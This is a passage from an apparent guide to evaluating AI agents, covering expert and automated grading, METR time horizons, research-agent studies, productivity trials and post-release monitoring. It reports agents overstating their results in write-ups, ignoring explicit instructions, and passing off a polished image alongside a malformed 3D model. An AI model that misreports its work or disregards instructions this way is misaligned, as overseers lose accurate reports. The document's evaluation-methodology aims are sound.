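GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. They spent more than an hour on average grading each comparison, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreements. Professionals often disagree about what makes a good report. The comparisons also weren't fully blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

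RLI's evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but nearly every project failed in those early runs, so they would have agreed about 95% of the time by chance alone. The figure is therefore weak evidence that they agreed about which projects succeeded.

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so both teams built automated graders. GDPval's agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five points below the experts' agreement with one another. The Center for AI Safety tuned its grader until it passed about 3% of the work of four older models, close to the human figure of 3.3%, and then tried it on two newer models:

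| Model | Human evaluators | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The grader ranked the models well but made the newer ones look two to three times as successful as they were. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted an accurate picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, along with a malformed 3D model. To notice that the model was malformed, a grader has to open the file in the right program and examine it, which current agents do poorly. A developer who relied on the automated scores would have greatly overestimated the pace of progress.

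An organisation can get more relevant evidence by testing agents on its own work. Epoch AI did this with tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it expects of human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the grading criteria. This doesn't mean that 65% of the work was ready to use, because a report that meets nine of ten criteria can be worthless if the tenth is that the figures are correct.

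### Time horizons

METR's time horizon turns a set of pass rates into a quantity that is easier to picture, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The procedure is:

1. Have people with relevant skills attempt each task, and average the times of those who succeed. The average is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very slow attempts. Where nobody has timed a task, estimate how long it would take.
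2. Run the agent several times on every task.
3. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time t:

   P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

4. Read off h, the human time at which the curve passes 50%. The slope β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6. The agent should succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It should reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes. A company that needs dependable work should therefore look at the 80% horizon, and requiring repeated success (pass^k) would shorten it further.

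The horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work on its own. An agent with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, or fail after running all night.

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The objections to the method matter because forecasters have relied heavily on this trend.

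One objection is that the tasks are a narrow selection, because they had to be self-contained and software had to be able to grade them. METR responded in July 2025 by estimating horizons from benchmarks in other fields. Horizons were growing quickly in many of them, but for operating a computer through its screen they were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A more basic problem is that the method assumes tasks that take people longer are harder for agents, which wasn't true on RLI. Agents could produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. A curve fitted to these results would be nearly flat, so its 50% point would mean very little.

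Another objection is that real work is messier than test tasks. METR tested this by scoring its longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as having no clear feedback or needing to coordinate with others. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. This supports METR's estimate of how fast agents are improving more than its estimate of how capable they are. The evidence is limited because the average task had only about three of the 16 features and none had more than eight. METR's merge studies suggest that agents' measured capability falls a great deal when maintainers judge the work.

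The human times also depend on who does the tasks. On a small set of issues from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR reasonably argues that an agent resembles a capable newcomer more than an experienced employee. But a manager who reads "one hour" as an hour of an experienced employee's time will overestimate the agent.

The task suite now has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models precisely. If an agent solves almost everything in the suite, the 50% point lies beyond most of the data, and a few failures can move it by many hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's range, for example, is 5 to 40 hours when cheating counts as failure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. For the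 strongest models, a horizon is better read as evidence that an agent can do many tasks that take several hours than as an exact number.

### Research agents judged on their findings

Research is hard to grade automatically because an agent can write working code, run experiments and produce a tidy paper without discovering anything. Two studies from 2026 therefore graded the agents' findings.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents try to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper. The published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. An agent's score is the improvement from its method as a percentage of the improvement from the published one. If the published method raised a model's accuracy by 20 points and the agent's method raised it by 3, the agent would score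 15%.

That was also the best real result, which GPT-5.6 Sol achieved after experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both agents overstated their results in their write-ups, so a grader that read only the write-ups would probably have scored the agents too high. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

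The other study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), used "shadow evaluations", in which an agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's original authors grade its answer. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training. On two such questions, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. A second model in a different harness failed in similar ways.

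According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers' own account, the transcripts show that the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. The agents answered criticism by adding caveats to existing findings, and they ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. A benchmark of short coding tasks would not reveal these habits.

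Both studies compare agents with human projects that succeeded, which is a high standard because many human projects fail. Neither shows how an average researcher would do with the same question and budget. The samples are also tiny, with one invention and two papers, and authors who have spent months on one approach may judge a different one harshly. Still, the studies are good evidence that the models tested could do the engineering in a research project far better than they could direct the project.

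### Controlled trials with users

Expert judgement can't show whether an agent helps its user. Someone who spends two hours correcting an agent's draft may end up with excellent work but save no time. A randomised trial measures this directly by randomly assigning who uses the agent, or for which tasks.

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in early 2025, described by Becker, Rush and colleagues in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

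Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% range 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%. This is a strong reason not to rely on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

The trial covered experts working on large projects they knew well, where an assistant has the least to add, so its result never applied to all programming. The tools are also long out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026. For programmers from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

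METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has 100 one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving 20 hours in 100, or 20%. If the programmer keeps out 20 of the tasks where AI helps, the trial would measure a saving of only 10 hours in 80, or 12.5%.

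Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any single task had taken. METR has been redesigning the experiment, and thinks AI probably speeds programmers up more now than it did in early 2025. A company could avoid some of these difficulties by randomising which version of an agent people get, since few users will refuse to work with last month's version. That would measure the gain from an update but not the total benefit of using AI.

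### When the test and the product differ

Even a realistic test can examine something different from what people use. A chatbot is a model plus hidden instructions, web search and safety filters, some of which may be missing when other software sends requests to the model through the developer interface (API).

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reports that researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics before the US midterm elections of November 2026. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

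Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. Testers can settle such a dispute by asking the same questions several times through both interfaces on the same day and publishing the results for each separately.

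Which version of a chatbot to test depends on the claim. Voters mostly use the website or app, so a claim about what voters see should rest on tests of those. An election office that builds its own assistant through the developer interface needs to test that assistant with the instructions and search tools it uses. Evaluators should also date their results, because companies can change a chatbot at any time, as Microsoft says it did with Copilot's election answers.

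### After release

Deployment finally shows whether the test scores predicted anything. For the agent that corrects orders in a web shop, useful records include:

- the share of requests it completes without a person taking over
- how often staff reverse its changes, or customers come back with the same problem
- attempts to break a rule, including those that a filter stopped
- cost and time per completed request
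- the mix of requests, since a sale or a new product may bring kinds that the test never covered.

These records can reveal a poor test. Suppose a new version of the agent raises the test score from 80% to 88%, and the shop sends it a random half of all requests. If staff reverse 6% of each version's changes, the extra eight points may reflect something customers don't need, or a fault in the grader. The shop should find out which before using the test to choose the next version.

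Complaints alone miss many failures. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests and 200 customers complain with good reason. Staff then read 200 randomly chosen cases from the other 9,800 and find mistakes in 6, or 3%. That suggests about 290 failures among the 9,800, so complaints revealed only about 40% of the total. Failures that draw no complaint are often of a different kind, such as charging slightly too much, and staff have to look for them.

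Anthropic recommends that teams turning reported failures into test cases start with the failures that affect users most. For Claude Code, it first relied on feedback from staff and users, then added tests for narrow qualities such as concision, and later for broader habits such as overcomplicating code. It combines these tests with monitoring, user research and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users.

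Suppose the web-shop agent changes the size of a jacket that the warehouse has already packed, and the customer gets the wrong one. The evaluator can turn this incident into a test as follows:

1. Restore the database as it stood just before the mistake, and replace the customer's personal details.
2. Decide what the agent should have done. Here it should have checked with the warehouse or told the customer that it was too late.
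3. Write a grader for that outcome, and check it with a correct solution and with the original mistake.
4. Run the agent as it was at the time, several times. If it fails only once in ten attempts, a single pass after the repair will prove little.
5. Add close variants, including an order that the warehouse hasn't packed, so that the agent doesn't learn to refuse every change.
6. Repair the agent, run the new tests along with all the old ones, and keep the new ones in the regression suite.

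Sometimes the tools caused the incident. If the database didn't record which orders were packed, no change to the model would have helped, and the shop should add that information first. The evaluator should also hide a few variants from the developers, because a team that fixes each incident separately can end up with an agent that handles orders for packed jackets correctly but still changes orders for packed shoes.
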